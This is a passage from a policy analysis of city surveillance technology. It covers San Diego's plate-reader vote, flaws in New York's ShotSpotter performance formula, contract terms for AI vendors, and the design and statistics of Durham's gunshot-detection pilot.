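Critics saw a clear violation of the rules, but the police told NBC 7 San Diego (*San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract*, 2026) that the policy was not limited to criminal cases, and that internal affairs had used plate readers in six investigations of specific misconduct allegations. In 2025 the department had described the permitted use as "official law enforcement purposes only", which could support either reading. The ordinance exempts technology that the city uses to investigate its own employees, but the woman was not an employee.

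Campillo withdrew his support and demanded an audit. Marni von Wilpert, another member who had voted for the plate readers in 2025, also turned against them. Mayor Todd Gloria, who in October had said limiting the cameras would make "life easier for criminals", promised not to veto a decision to end the program. The council president moved the annual review forward from December, and on 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw its authorisation. It also voted 5–2 to end the streetlight cameras, and kept dozens of other police technologies. By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access to the system.

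The votes give a rough idea of how much the scandal mattered. If everyone else had voted as they did in December 2025, Whitburn's change alone would have turned 5–3 into a 4–4 tie. Campillo and von Wilpert then made it 6–2, enough to override a veto on the nine-member council. So months of campaigning, along with fear of federal immigration enforcement, had brought the council close to an even split before anyone knew about the internal affairs searches. The scandal then added the votes for a veto-proof majority. It probably also changed the margin, since members who might have defended the cameras in October had little to gain by doing so in November.

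Because the ordinance put authorisation up for review every year, the council could withdraw it at a scheduled vote without having to prove that Flock had broken its contract. In earlier reviews, Campillo had defended the cameras on the record by citing the use policy, so he could not easily dismiss evidence that police were stretching it.

The board's four demands would probably not have prevented the searches. They dealt with Flock, the division of duties and the quality of the city's reporting, whereas police employees ran these searches. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) suggested that software should refuse a search without a valid incident number. That would stop an officer from looking up a former partner out of curiosity, but not internal affairs, which had a real case. Only a policy that made clear whether misconduct investigations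 were allowed, and whose cars investigators could look up, would have settled the matter in advance.

### Who gets heard

A committee's vote can be a poor guide to how the full council will vote. Oakland's council considered its own Flock contract at about the same time as San Diego's. In November 2025 its Public Safety Committee split 2–2 and so did not recommend the deal, but the contract went to the full council anyway, which approved it 7–1 in December. San Diego's committee had been unanimous, and its council then split 5–3.

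Speakers at a hearing are a poor guide to what residents think. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, matched voter records to people who spoke at planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns. The speakers were older than other voters, more often male, and more likely to own their homes. They also opposed new housing far more than the electorate did.

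Surveillance hearings may attract a different crowd. Elo-Rivera said before the final vote in San Diego that some of the most persistent opponents were young people who knew the technology well. The TRUST SD Coalition, which Axios describes as an alliance of 60 nonprofits, had also been fighting camera networks since the first smart streetlights. Victims of car theft have no comparable group to bring them to city hall, and immigrants who fear deportation may stay away from a room full of police. The council could reasonably treat the testimony as a list of concerns to answer, but not as a measure of public opinion.

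The neighbourhood meetings are meant to reach more people, but some in San Diego had low turnout, according to StateScoop. A city can also recruit residents, as Durham did for focus groups. These groups can include people who would never sign up to speak, and a moderator can ask them what they would accept in return for faster help. A city would need a survey to learn what share of its residents agree, because focus groups are too small to show this.

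It is even harder to establish whether surveillance ordinances change what cities buy. San Diego's council approved all 54 technologies in December 2025 and withdrew two of them a year later. Those numbers can understate the ordinance's effect, because they leave out anything the police decided not to propose to avoid having to defend it in public. But the ordinance can't fully explain the two withdrawals, since KPBS reported that 20 places around the country had voted to reject, disable or end Flock systems in 2025. Comparisons with cities that have no such law are also imperfect, because cities that pass one tend to be more suspicious of surveillance already.

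### Delay, workload and secrecy

Police departments complain that these laws slow them down. Final approval of San Diego's plate readers took nearly eight months of discussion, according to the San Diego Police Department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023). But three and a half of those months came after the council had approved the use policy, while the city was still arranging the contract, so the ordinance can account for at most four and a half months. The police can also use the exception in a real emergency.

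The complaint about workload has more merit. San Diego counted about 300 technologies under its original ordinance, in departments as different as fire and libraries. When the council considered extending the first deadline in 2023, the board had not fully reviewed any of them, and it would have had to review seven or eight a month to finish by September 2026. The council extended the grace period for existing technology from one year to four, and in early 2024 it voted 6–2 to narrow the law. According to Axios (2024), the majority argued that the city was spending time on uncontroversial systems, such as key cards for its own buildings.

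The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2023) partly agreed. It supported reducing the ordinance's administrative work as long as its goals stayed the same, and thought that possibly none of the ACLU lawyers behind the model law had procurement experience. Two years later, the board pointed out that San Diego had no paid privacy staff, so people without the relevant training were writing the reports.

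The council's main remedy was to exempt whole categories of technology. The exemption for key cards was easy to justify, but the amended ordinance also contains the exemption that the police relied on for Nova, and another for city staff assigned to federal task forces. A better remedy is the law's approach to technology the city already had, in which the board ranks each item by its potential effect on civil rights and reviews the most serious first. Extra staff and a short form for harmless products would also save time while keeping all technology subject to council oversight.

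Police also worry that a public report will teach criminals how to avoid detection. San Diego's ordinance addresses this by letting departments leave out confidential or sensitive information, describe locations in general terms, and brief the council on cybersecurity in private. The coalition's representative told the council in December 2025 that the police had gone too far with "redactions, secrecy". Residents can't judge that dispute without seeing the missing text. The board or an independent auditor could read it confidentially and report whether the police had good reason to withhold it.

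Even a complete report depends on what the police think they need to disclose. The ordinance requires them to report violations of the use policy every year, but they believed the policy allowed the internal affairs searches, so they saw no violation to report. The public learned of the searches from a journalist 15 months later.

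## Writing the contract

San Diego's advisory board wanted a separate agreement with Flock because the plate readers ran under an addendum to the streetlight contract, which left the company's duties vague. Spelling out a company's duties helps only if the contract measures the right thing. The New York City police contract with ShotSpotter has a numerical target, monthly scores and a financial penalty, and the company usually meets the target. But it could also meet the target by issuing more alerts, including ones that send officers to fireworks.

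### New York's 90% target

New York's police signed their first ShotSpotter agreement in 2014, for about 15 square miles, and later expanded the system to about 90. When they renewed in 2021, for three years and $22 million, they added a service level agreement, the part of a contract that sets measurable performance targets and the penalty for missing them. The system has to detect at least 90% of outdoor gunfire in the coverage area, excluding silenced weapons and small-calibre rounds, and locate it to within 25 metres.

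The New York City Comptroller, whose auditors examined the contract in 2024, gives the formula behind the monthly score for each borough:

performance = published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

A published alert is any sound that the company's reviewers pass on to the police as probable gunfire. In this contract, a missed incident is a confirmed outdoor shooting that the system did not detect. A false negative is a shooting that the sensors picked up but the software or a reviewer dismissed as something else.

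In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives. Its score was therefore

105 / (105 + 25 + 5) = 105 / 135 = 78%.

Now suppose that the reviewers had been more lenient and had sent the police another 100 alerts, every one of them for fireworks. The score would have risen to

205 / (205 + 25 + 5) = 205 / 235 = 87%.

The company would have reached 90% if it had published 165 more false alerts. It meets the target whenever it publishes at least nine alerts for each shooting it misses, whether or not those alerts are correct.

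The formula also counts an alert in the company's favour without evidence of a shooting, but counts a miss against it only if the police confirm that someone fired a gun. If police confirmed a fifth of Manhattan's alerts that February, the highest citywide rate in any month the auditors sampled, the system caught 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%. The real figure may be quite different, but this calculation applies the same standard to hits and misses.

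The formula doesn't count misses that the police never learn about. They learn of misses from 911 calls and patrols, and people often don't call. Of the 122 confirmed shootings that ShotSpotter reported in June 2023, 33 had no matching 911 call. If the system had missed those 33, the police might not have found out.

The penalty is small. If a borough scores below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the company owes the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. At the 2021 price, each credit is roughly $3,100 per square mile, and credits in all four quarters would total about 15% of the borough's annual fee. Manhattan missed the target in eight months of 2022. The target took effect only that March, but if the contract uses calendar quarters, Manhattan's scores would have triggered credits for the second and third quarters.

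SoundThinking blamed Manhattan's results on noise, dense building and the type of construction in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors. By the first half of 2023, every borough was above 90%. The formula cannot show whether the sensors improved or the reviewers began letting more sounds through. Over the same period, the citywide share of alerts that police confirmed fell from 17–20% in two sampled months of 2022 to 8–13% in early 2023. More lenient reviewers would produce that pattern, but so would a drop in real gunfire or less thorough searches by officers.

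### What the alerts cost and what they bring

The auditors' other measure was the confirmed-shooting rate, which was 13% in June 2023. They also estimated that officers spent an average of 32 minutes at scenes where they could not confirm a shot and 20 minutes where they decided there had been none. Those alerts took a total of 427 hours in one month, or 36 twelve-hour shifts, if one officer answered each alert, and twice as many if two did. The police did not track this time, so the auditors had to calculate it by matching two sets of records by hand.

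The 427 hours were probably not all wasted, since some of the unconfirmed alerts were probably real gunfire, and searching the scene of a real shooting is police work even if officers find nothing. The police also pointed out that officers already on patrol respond to the alerts, so no one is called in on overtime. The alerts are therefore more likely to leave officers less time for other calls than to increase the budget.

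In return, officers arrive sooner. In June 2023 they reached ShotSpotter alerts in an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about outdoor shots. The difference of 1 minute 38 seconds is about a third of the five-minute advantage claimed in publicly available data. The police replied that the real advantage is larger, since a witness may hesitate for minutes before calling. The 911 figure does leave out this delay, but neither the police nor the auditors can measure it.

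In a reply quoted in the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024), the police also argued against judging the system by confirmed shootings, because the officers' presence deters crime even when they find nothing. They admitted that this effect is hard to quantify. They also complained that the auditors had asked for a better performance standard without proposing one. The complaint was fair, because the recommendation called only for "more meaningful" standards that took unconfirmed alerts into account.

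### The dispute over the renewal

The contract was due to expire in December 2024. The auditors advised the police not to renew it without a more thorough evaluation. The police answered in June that there was no time for one, and the auditors replied that almost six months remained.

In February 2025 the comptroller, Brad Lander, refused to register the ShotSpotter renewal. His power over registration covers only procedure, so he could not refuse because of performance. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the package added an optional fourth year, at $85,097 per square mile, to a contract that allowed a three-year renewal. The police had also signed changed terms without the required legal approvals.

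SoundThinking called the problem an "easily reconcilable technicality" and said the police had asked for the extra year. It also denied that the contract lacked performance standards and penalties. But Lander's office had made the narrower claim that the company faced no penalty for false alerts, which the formula supports.

The company was right that the refusal was a technicality. Thirteen days later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The announcement described the contractual target as a "90% accuracy rate", reported an average of 94% for 2024, and mentioned no limit on false alerts. The 94% figure probably comes from the contract formula, in which case it is not the percentage of alerts that were gunfire, though most readers would take it that way.

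The contract's three-year term ends in December 2027. New York can expect to bargain from an unusually strong position for a city then, because it supplied 27% of SoundThinking's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a company filing.

New York may also have better data by that time. In August 2026 the city council voted unanimously to make the police publish, quarterly from 2027, the date, time and place of incidents in which someone fires a gun but hits nobody (Parascandola, 2026, *NYPD to begin releasing data on 'shots fired' incidents*). What appears to be the same bill called for weekly reports when it was introduced in June (intro.nyc, 2026, *NYC Council Introduction 935*). The auditors had wanted more data, including the number of alerts, the share confirmed and the hours spent on the rest. Without a count of alerts, outsiders still won't be able to tell how many were not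 confirmed as gunfire.

### A term that counts false alerts

A contract needs one standard for shootings the system misses and another for alerts it should not have sent. A city could start from a draft like this:

> Each quarter the vendor must meet two standards. First, at least 90% of confirmed outdoor shootings in the coverage area must produce an alert within 60 seconds that is accurate to 25 metres. Second, the city draws 300 alerts at random, and independent reviewers examine the recording, the scene report and any video for each. No more than 10% of the alerts they can classify may be something other than gunfire, and the city publishes the number they cannot classify. If the vendor misses either standard, it owes a credit that grows with the shortfall.

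The contract would also have to define a confirmed shooting, for example as one supported by casings, damage, video, a victim or a reliable witness, and require the vendor to hand over the recordings.

Manhattan had 105 alerts in February 2022. Suppose, for illustration, that 63 were gunfire and that the reviewers could classify all 105. The table shows each score before and after the company adds 100 false alerts.

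| Measure | 105 alerts | 205 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| New York's formula | 78% | 87% |
| Detection (63 of 93 shootings) | 68% | 68% |
| False alerts | 40% | 69% |

Under the draft, the extra alerts do nothing for detection and make the second score much worse.

The limits of 90% and 10% are placeholders, and a city would do better to base them on results from its own streets. Sample size also matters. If exactly 10% of alerts are false, a sample of 300 will usually give a result between 7% and 13%, but a sample of 100 could easily give 5% or 15%, so a vendor would have good reason to refuse a penalty based on the smaller sample.

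Vendors have other reasons to resist such a term. An alert without evidence may still be correct, and a company does not want to lose money because an officer failed to look for casings in the dark. It also can't control how many fireworks people set off. To send fewer false alerts, its reviewers would have to dismiss more doubtful sounds, and some of those would be shootings, perhaps with a victim nobody had reported. A vendor may also fear that rivals and critics in other cities would quote its false-alert rate. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for governments that buy AI, warns that unrealistic accuracy demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

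The draft deals with the first objection by leaving unclassifiable alerts out of the score, and a city could also leave out the nights around New Year and 4 July. The trade-off between false alerts and missed shootings will remain, but elected officials should decide how many false alerts to accept for each additional shooting detected. Under New York's formula, the vendor's reviewers decide, and their company can lose money only if they are too strict.

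### What government contracts usually leave out

In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% were boilerplate, such as clauses on events beyond either side's control. Another 5.3% dealt with transparency, including audit rights and reporting, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability, including tests for bias.

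The 2.4% comes to about 90 provisions, so more than half of the 215 contracts had none, even if no contract had more than one. That is more worrying than the low share itself, since one good audit clause may be enough for a contract. These are state contracts for many purposes, and city police contracts could be better or worse.

Gaps like these spread through cooperative purchases. Kim and Kesari examined a separate collection of more than 600 state AI contracts and found that over four in five came through a single purchasing group. The average contract lasted seven years.

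The best-known American templates come from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the city's privacy staff found vendors reluctant to answer questions about data, and in November 2023 they gathered about 50 agencies with similar complaints. Agencies can use the coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* to ask a vendor for, among other things, a description of its product's function, default settings, intended setting for use, and training data.

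The FactSheet has spread to hundreds of vendors, but it has produced little evidence. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people on the vendor side and ten in the public sector. They found that vendors often used the 23 questions to advertise, and that answers often lacked the design and testing details a buyer needs. When the coalition reviews a sheet, it mainly checks whether the sheet is complete. Most of the vendors interviewed sold office or resident-service software, so police vendors may behave differently.

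Kim and Kesari want governments to require a fact sheet before they award or renew a contract, and an update whenever the vendor retrains the model. It is probably more useful for a city to discuss the sheet with the vendor and then write the few answers that matter, such as a measured error rate, into the contract, rather than make every answer binding. Kuehnert and colleagues found that fear of legal risk was already one reason vendors were guarded, and vendors might disclose even less if the whole sheet were binding.

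The coalition also offers a Vendor Agreement, an addendum that a city can attach to an ordinary contract. Johnson and colleagues write that it requires the vendor to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance. Most of the cities they studied planned to use only the parts that seemed most important to them. The European Union also has model clauses, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. These cover matters like documentation, human oversight and accuracy, but not payment or liability, which the buyer has to negotiate separately.

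### Data, audits and updates

Sacramento's 2025 agreement with SoundThinking is an example of a contract based on the vendor's own form. The document the city published consists of general terms for all the company's products and an addendum for ShotSpotter. The clauses below come from the general terms.

SoundThinking owns the data from its ShotSpotter service. "ShotSpotter Data" includes everything that anyone creates or stores while providing the service, down to the information in each alert. The city has only a licence to use it internally, which ends with the contract. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had written their own contract templates, which could give the city ownership of any data the vendor collected. SoundThinking told investors in 2026 that it would keep using its growing database of gunfire and other sounds to improve its products. A city may be happy to contribute,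 but Eslami and colleagues advise local governments to watch for vendors that want to keep residents' data and train models on it. A contract can require written permission before a vendor does either.

Contracts need a separate clause on data sharing, especially for plate readers. In San Diego, a configuration error opened the city's records to nearly 13,000 unauthorised searches. New York's mayor included the police contract with Vigilant Solutions, a plate reader company, in a review of how city agencies comply with immigration sanctuary laws, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *S.T.O.P. Welcomes Mamdani Review of NYPD Contract With ICE Vendor* (2026). The company was under scrutiny for sharing plate records with federal immigration authorities. A contract can turn sharing off by default, name the agencies that may search, and require the vendor to log every search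 and notify the city before answering a subpoena. Sacramento's agreement requires this notice, but only for information the city has marked as confidential.

Audit rights determine whether anyone can check that the contract's other terms are being met. Under Sacramento's ShotSpotter terms, the city may not give contractors or other outsiders access to the service without the company's written consent. That rule could cover a university team hired to evaluate ShotSpotter, which would let the vendor decide who examines its product. A city should reserve the right to appoint an evaluator, share the data with them and publish the results.

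Few buyers think about updates, although an AI product can change a great deal during a five-year contract. SoundThinking may modify its service at its own discretion and must give 30 days' notice only if it removes or disables a major feature. If the city relied on that feature and the company can't restore it, the city may end the contract and get a partial refund. The company doesn't have to give similar notice when it retrains its classifier, even though retraining could suddenly change the number of false alerts.

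New applications automatically come under the existing terms. This is convenient for small improvements, but SoundThinking has already connected ShotSpotter to drones in 16 cities, and a council that approved microphones may want to consider drones separately. A National Law Review discussion of AI contracts recommends that vendors disclose model updates and other material changes. A city could also require that new features stay off until it accepts them in writing, and that the vendor test each new version of a model on the same recordings as the old one.

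If the classifier got worse, Sacramento would have trouble arguing that the company had broken the contract. The company warrants that its software will substantially match documentation that the company writes, and it does not promise error-free service.

### Public records, liability and leaving

The agreement treats its own terms, including the price, as SoundThinking's confidential information unless the law forbids this. Sacramento still published the whole document because its city code requires public notice of large contracts. Alert data is harder to obtain because the agreement classifies it as a trade secret. Kim and Kesari describe an Idaho agency that refused to reveal how it calculated people's benefits, claiming that the formula was a vendor's secret. A contract can avoid a similar dispute by requiring the vendor to mark in advance each item it considers secret, and to defend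 that claim at its own expense when someone requests the record.

Some secrecy is justified. ShotSpotter agreed not to share the exact locations of its sensors after a privacy review by the Policing Project at New York University found a small risk that someone could use the microphones to listen to people nearby. New York's police don't know exactly where the sensors are, which made it harder for the comptroller's auditors to check their placement. An independent auditor could check the locations in confidence.

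The liability clause determines who pays if someone sues the city. One vendor manager told Johnson and colleagues that he asks AI companies whether they will cover the city if it is sued for bias. SoundThinking agrees to cover Sacramento for harm caused by its own wrongful acts and errors, less any share that is the city's fault. It caps its total liability at twice the annual fee (about $1.06 million at the contract's average price) or its available insurance, whichever is higher. The cap applies to a claim by someone whom officers injured after a false alert, but not to patent and copyright claims.

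A liability cap of $1 million may be enough for a gunshot detector, but large failures cost more. Michigan's unemployment agency used software that wrongly accused at least 34,000 people of fraud, which led to a $20 million settlement, according to Kim and Kesari. As a compromise between a low cap and unlimited liability, the National Law Review suggests a higher cap for specified harms such as data breaches or injury to third parties.

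The city also needs a termination for convenience clause, which lets it end the contract without proving that the vendor broke it. This is useful when the complaint is about false alerts and the contract does not count them. The clause is less useful if the city has already paid. SoundThinking generally bills renewals in full when the customer signs, so a city should ask for a refund of unused months or pay each quarter after the service is delivered. Quarterly payment would also let the city deduct a penalty straight away, whereas New York normally has to wait for the next annual invoice to receive its credit.

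A city that forgets its renewal date can get stuck with its current vendor. SoundThinking sends Sacramento its new price and terms about 90 days before the contract expires, and the service levels may change. Detroit's police wanted nine months to review competing offers, so a city that waits for the notice probably won't have time to run a competition.

Finally, the contract should set different data deletion rules for the city and the vendor. When Sacramento's contract with SoundThinking ends, each party must return or destroy the other's confidential information if the other asks. This protects city records that SoundThinking holds, provided the city marked them as confidential. But the alert data counts as SoundThinking's confidential information, so the clause, read literally, would let the company tell Sacramento to destroy its history of alerts. The city would need that history for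 court cases and for any later study of whether the system had worked. Public records and evidence laws would probably prevent this, but a safer contract would let the city keep a complete, usable copy of the alerts and require the vendor to delete what it holds on residents by a fixed date.

### Which AI rules bind a city

A US city mostly has to negotiate for these protections. Purchasing law, public records law and any surveillance ordinance apply to police technology, but few AI laws do.

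The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, binds cities in the European Union. Its prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and include a ban on software that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Makers of high-risk systems, including those for several police uses, must also produce technical documentation. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing. A European buyer should confirm the date for its product before signing.

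Kim and Kesari point to Colorado's AI Act, which requires reasonable care with high-risk systems. Legislators wrote it mainly for decisions about jobs, housing and loans, so it fits a gunshot detector poorly. They have already postponed its start once. California has published rules for buying generative AI, but they are for state agencies.

Federal rules are stricter as written, but they do not apply to cities. The AI in Government Act of 2020 and M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, apply to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary for everyone. A city can still copy the terms of any of these into its contract, which then binds the vendor to them.

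## Designing a pilot that can answer a question

To set a sensible limit on false alerts in a contract, a city needs some idea of how many to expect on its own streets. Many cities try to find out through a pilot, a limited trial meant to help them decide whether to use the technology more widely or for longer.

Most of what a pilot can establish depends on choices the city makes before it starts. Durham, North Carolina, ran one of the better documented pilots. Its police used ShotSpotter in a three-square-mile area from 15 December 2022 to 14 December 2023, and two outside economists studied the results. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) estimates how much sooner officers arrived and how many more shootings they learned about, but it could not establish whether the sensors reduced violence.

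### What to settle before the start

The city should begin with the decision it wants to make. Durham had to decide whether to pay for gunshot detection at all. Indianapolis also wanted to compare products, so the Indianapolis Metropolitan Police Department tried systems from three vendors over nine weeks. It bought none of them, according to its *IMPD Provides Public Safety Technology Update* (2024). Weekly View reported that the $1,012,445 set aside for gunshot detection would go to new Tasers instead.

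The next step is to choose which outcome to measure. Police in Lafayette, Louisiana, tested Flock's gunshot sensors because they wanted to reach gunfire sooner, locate it faster and collect more casings (Gagliano, *La. city testing Flock Safety’s acoustic gunshot detection sensors*). A police department can measure all of these within months if it keeps good records. Measuring violence takes much longer, and the sensors can distort the count. They alert police to shootings that nobody would have reported, so the number of confirmed shootings may rise even if people are firing fewer shots. Shootings that injure someone are a more reliable measure, because police hear about nearly all of them with or without sensors.

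The city then needs a comparison area and a baseline, meaning the level of that outcome before the technology arrived. Durham's pilot shows why it needs both. On the day the sensors went live, the police also raised the priority of every gunfire report in the city, so that two cars would normally respond instead of one. The median response time fell by 130 seconds from the year before in the pilot area, but it also fell by 56 seconds in the rest of Durham, which had no sensors. The best estimate of ShotSpotter's effect is therefore the difference, 74 seconds, rather than the full 130.

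The rest of the city was a weaker comparison for violence. The pilot area covered 2.7% of Durham's land but had 29% of the city's shootings with injuries, and the numbers in the two areas did not rise and fall together. A city with several similar trouble spots could draw lots to decide which ones get sensors. This would give a much fairer comparison, though officials might not like leaving the worst area to chance.

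A pilot's length and area should depend on how often the outcome being studied occurs. Durham's police received more than 1,400 reports of gunfire in the pilot area in a year, plenty for studying response times, but only 52 of the incidents left someone wounded or dead. A full year also covers every season, unlike a nine-week pilot.

Officers should respond to alerts and 911 calls in the same way, or the results will reflect differences in the city's dispatch rules. Durham sent two cars to each, without lights or sirens. It also told officers not to detain or arrest anyone solely because of an alert. The police received no complaints about these responses during the year.

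An independent evaluation depends on the data the police provide. Fayetteville, also in North Carolina, renewed ShotSpotter for $210,000 on the condition that it be independently evaluated, CityView reported. But the records researchers received did not show how 911-only incidents turned out or whether officers had confirmed a gunshot, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2025). The researchers therefore could not tell whether alerts were more or less productive than 911 calls. Officers can easily record this information at the scene, but nobody can reconstruct it a year later.

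The budget should cover all spending the pilot adds, including officers' time. Finally, the council should decide in advance which results would lead it to continue and which would lead it to stop. Otherwise, a pilot may gradually become permanent. Pittsburgh started with three square miles in December 2014 and now has sensors across nearly a third of the city, according to Burdelski, in *ShotSpotter hastens police response but has little impact on arrests, audit finds*. That expansion may have been reasonable, but a council can better judge whether to expand if it sets its criteria before seeing the results.

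### What Durham got for its money

Cook and Soliman sorted the year's 1,447 notifications by who reported the gunfire and what officers found:

| Source | Someone shot | Confirmed, nobody hit | Unconfirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 2 | 71 | 752 | 825 |
| ShotSpotter and 911 | 24 | 72 | 118 | 214 |
| 911 only | 26 | 87 | 295 | 408 |
| Total | 52 | 230 | 1,165 | 1,447 |

Police confirmed 282 shootings and knew about 73 of them (26%) only because of ShotSpotter. Officers collected casings or other evidence in 71 of the 73 cases and made arrests in seven, six of them directly tied to the shooting. These results are the clearest benefit of the pilot, since without ShotSpotter the police would probably have had nothing to investigate.

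The system added much less when someone was hurt. Residents called 911 about 50 of the 52 incidents with victims, while ShotSpotter sent alerts for only half. Some of the shots it missed were fired indoors or inside cars, but in eight of the incidents, which left 14 people wounded or dead, a reviewer made a mistake or the equipment failed.

Officers reached the scene faster, but this did not noticeably improve their investigations. When a resident had called 911, police in the pilot area were no more likely to make an arrest, collect evidence or find a witness than expected from the trend in the rest of the city. For shootings with victims, the estimated effect was negative, though too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

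The city paid SoundThinking $197,500, with the first three months free, and paid another company $27,925 to connect the alerts to its dispatch software. The direct cost per confirmed shooting that nobody phoned in was therefore

$225,425 / 73 ≈ $3,100.

For each shooting-related arrest among these cases, it was about $37,600.

These figures leave out the cost of officers' time. Each of the 825 ShotSpotter-only alerts normally sent out two cars. If each car was busy for 17 minutes, roughly the median response time plus the median time on scene for incidents with a 911 call, the alerts would have taken about 450 hours. With one officer per car, at an assumed $60 an hour, the cost per shooting rises to about $3,500. The real cost could be lower, because most of these alerts led to nothing, or higher, because a few scenes keep officers busy for hours.

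Durham could have saved some of that time. Alerts for only one or two shots made up 60% of all ShotSpotter alerts but only 30% of those that police confirmed. Cook and Soliman suggested sending a single car to one- or two-shot alerts, which would hinder investigations slightly.

Whether $3,100 is a good price depends on the value of knowing about the shootings. In July 2023 officers reached a badly wounded man less than four minutes after a shooting and stopped the bleeding. ShotSpotter's first alert came 47 seconds before the first 911 call, so it may have saved his life, but no one can be sure. US environmental regulators value a life at $11.4 million when they weigh costs and benefits. By that standard, a 2% chance of saving one life a year would justify the direct cost. Cook and Soliman add that a city with a limited budget also has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

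### Why the pilot could not measure violence

The pilot area had 247 shootings with injuries in the four years before the sensors arrived, an average of about 62 a year. The annual count would vary even if nothing in the neighbourhood changed. The city can use a short calculation to find how large a change would have to be to distinguish it from chance.

Suppose that shootings occur independently of one another and at a steady underlying rate. The yearly count then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is the square root of the average. Here this is √62, or about 8 shootings. The four-year average is itself uncertain, because it also comes from a limited number of shootings. With both sources of chance included, the standard deviation of the difference between the pilot year and the average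 is

√(62 + 62/4) ≈ 8.8.

Researchers usually accept a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. That threshold lies 1.96 standard deviations from zero:

1.96 × 8.8 ≈ 17 shootings, or 28% of 62.

The pilot year would therefore have to bring fewer than about 45 shootings, or more than about 79, to stand out.

Even a true fall of 28% would not be enough for a reliable test. The count would be expected to land right on the threshold, and chance would push it to the wrong side about half the time. To detect a fall four times in five, the expected count has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations lower:

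(1.96 + 0.84) × 8.8 ≈ 25 shootings, or 40% of 62.

A program that prevented one shooting in five would be a great success, and Durham's pilot would probably have missed it.

The 40% is optimistic because neither assumption quite holds. One shooting can provoke another in revenge, so shootings cluster and the count varies more than the formula predicts. The underlying rate also changed, with an exceptional spike in Durham in 2020 and 2021. A comparison area helps account for citywide changes like that, but its own count also varies by chance. Using the rest of Durham would increase the random error by about a fifth.

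A larger area helps, but slowly, since the detectable percentage shrinks only with the square root of the number of shootings. The same calculation gives:

| Shootings with injuries in a normal year | Change that stands out from chance | True fall detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 62 (pilot area) | 28% | 40% |
| 214 (all of Durham) | 15% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 10% |

Even with sensors across the whole city, Durham could not have reliably detected a 10% fall. Researchers who study the effect on violence therefore combine many years of data, sometimes from many places. Chicago was preparing a new public safety technology pilot in October 2026, according to *Chicago launches public safety technology pilot two years after ShotSpotter ended* (Moreno, 2026). Chicago has far more shootings than Durham, but a trial in a few of its neighbourhoods could still be too small to detect a 10%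 fall reliably.

The actual numbers were well within the range of chance. The 52 incidents with victims in the pilot year were 16% below the four-year average, but Durham's police reported an 11% increase in shootings from 2022 to 2023, according to Duke Chronicle's *Durham City Council votes to end controversial ShotSpotter program* (2024). The police may have counted different incidents. A supporter could have quoted the first figure and an opponent the second, but neither would have proved whether ShotSpotter affected violence. The data also don't show that ShotSpotter had no effect, though people might conclude that from reports that the police found no significant impact.

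### How the council decided

The contract ended before the evaluation was ready. In December 2023 the city council voted 4–2 against a three-month extension, INDY Week reported, so the sensors were off while Cook and Soliman finished their work. This probably made the final decision fairer, because officers were no longer relying on the service.

The researchers presented their results in February 2024 without recommending for or against ShotSpotter. In March the council rejected a three-year, $650,000 contract, again by 4–2. Police Chief Patrice Andrews had spoken in favour of the technology but said she respected the decision.

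Council members disagreed about the pilot's purpose. Mark-Anthony Middleton, who voted for the contract, said nobody had promised that ShotSpotter would reduce gun violence, only that officers would arrive faster and know where to go. Javiera Caballero, who voted against it, answered by reading out the company's 2019 pitch, which called the product a "critical component of a comprehensive gun violence reduction strategy", according to INDY Week. She accepted the response-time data but accused the product's advocates of changing their argument to sell it.

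A written rule could have settled this before the city spent any money. The pilot would have passed if the council had agreed to continue as long as ShotSpotter led police to 50 confirmed shootings that nobody phoned in and shortened the median response by a minute. It would have failed if the council had required ten incidents that nobody phoned in and that had victims, because there were only two. Both tests are defensible, and they reflect different views of what gunshot detection is worth. Requiring violence to fall by 10% would have been a bad test, because the pilot was so small that the result would have depended on luck.

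A rule might not have changed any votes. Many of the residents who spoke at the hearing objected to more policing or wanted the money for other services, and faster response times would not have addressed those concerns. But the council could have had that argument before the pilot rather than after.

### New York's subway scanners and the case against their maker

New York's 2024 trial of weapons scanners was much smaller and left more questions unanswered. In March, Mayor Eric Adams introduced a scanner from the Massachusetts company Evolv and said the police would test such equipment in some subway stations, according to Fortune (2024). The 30-day trial began in July. Adams predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect a gun, CBS News reported.

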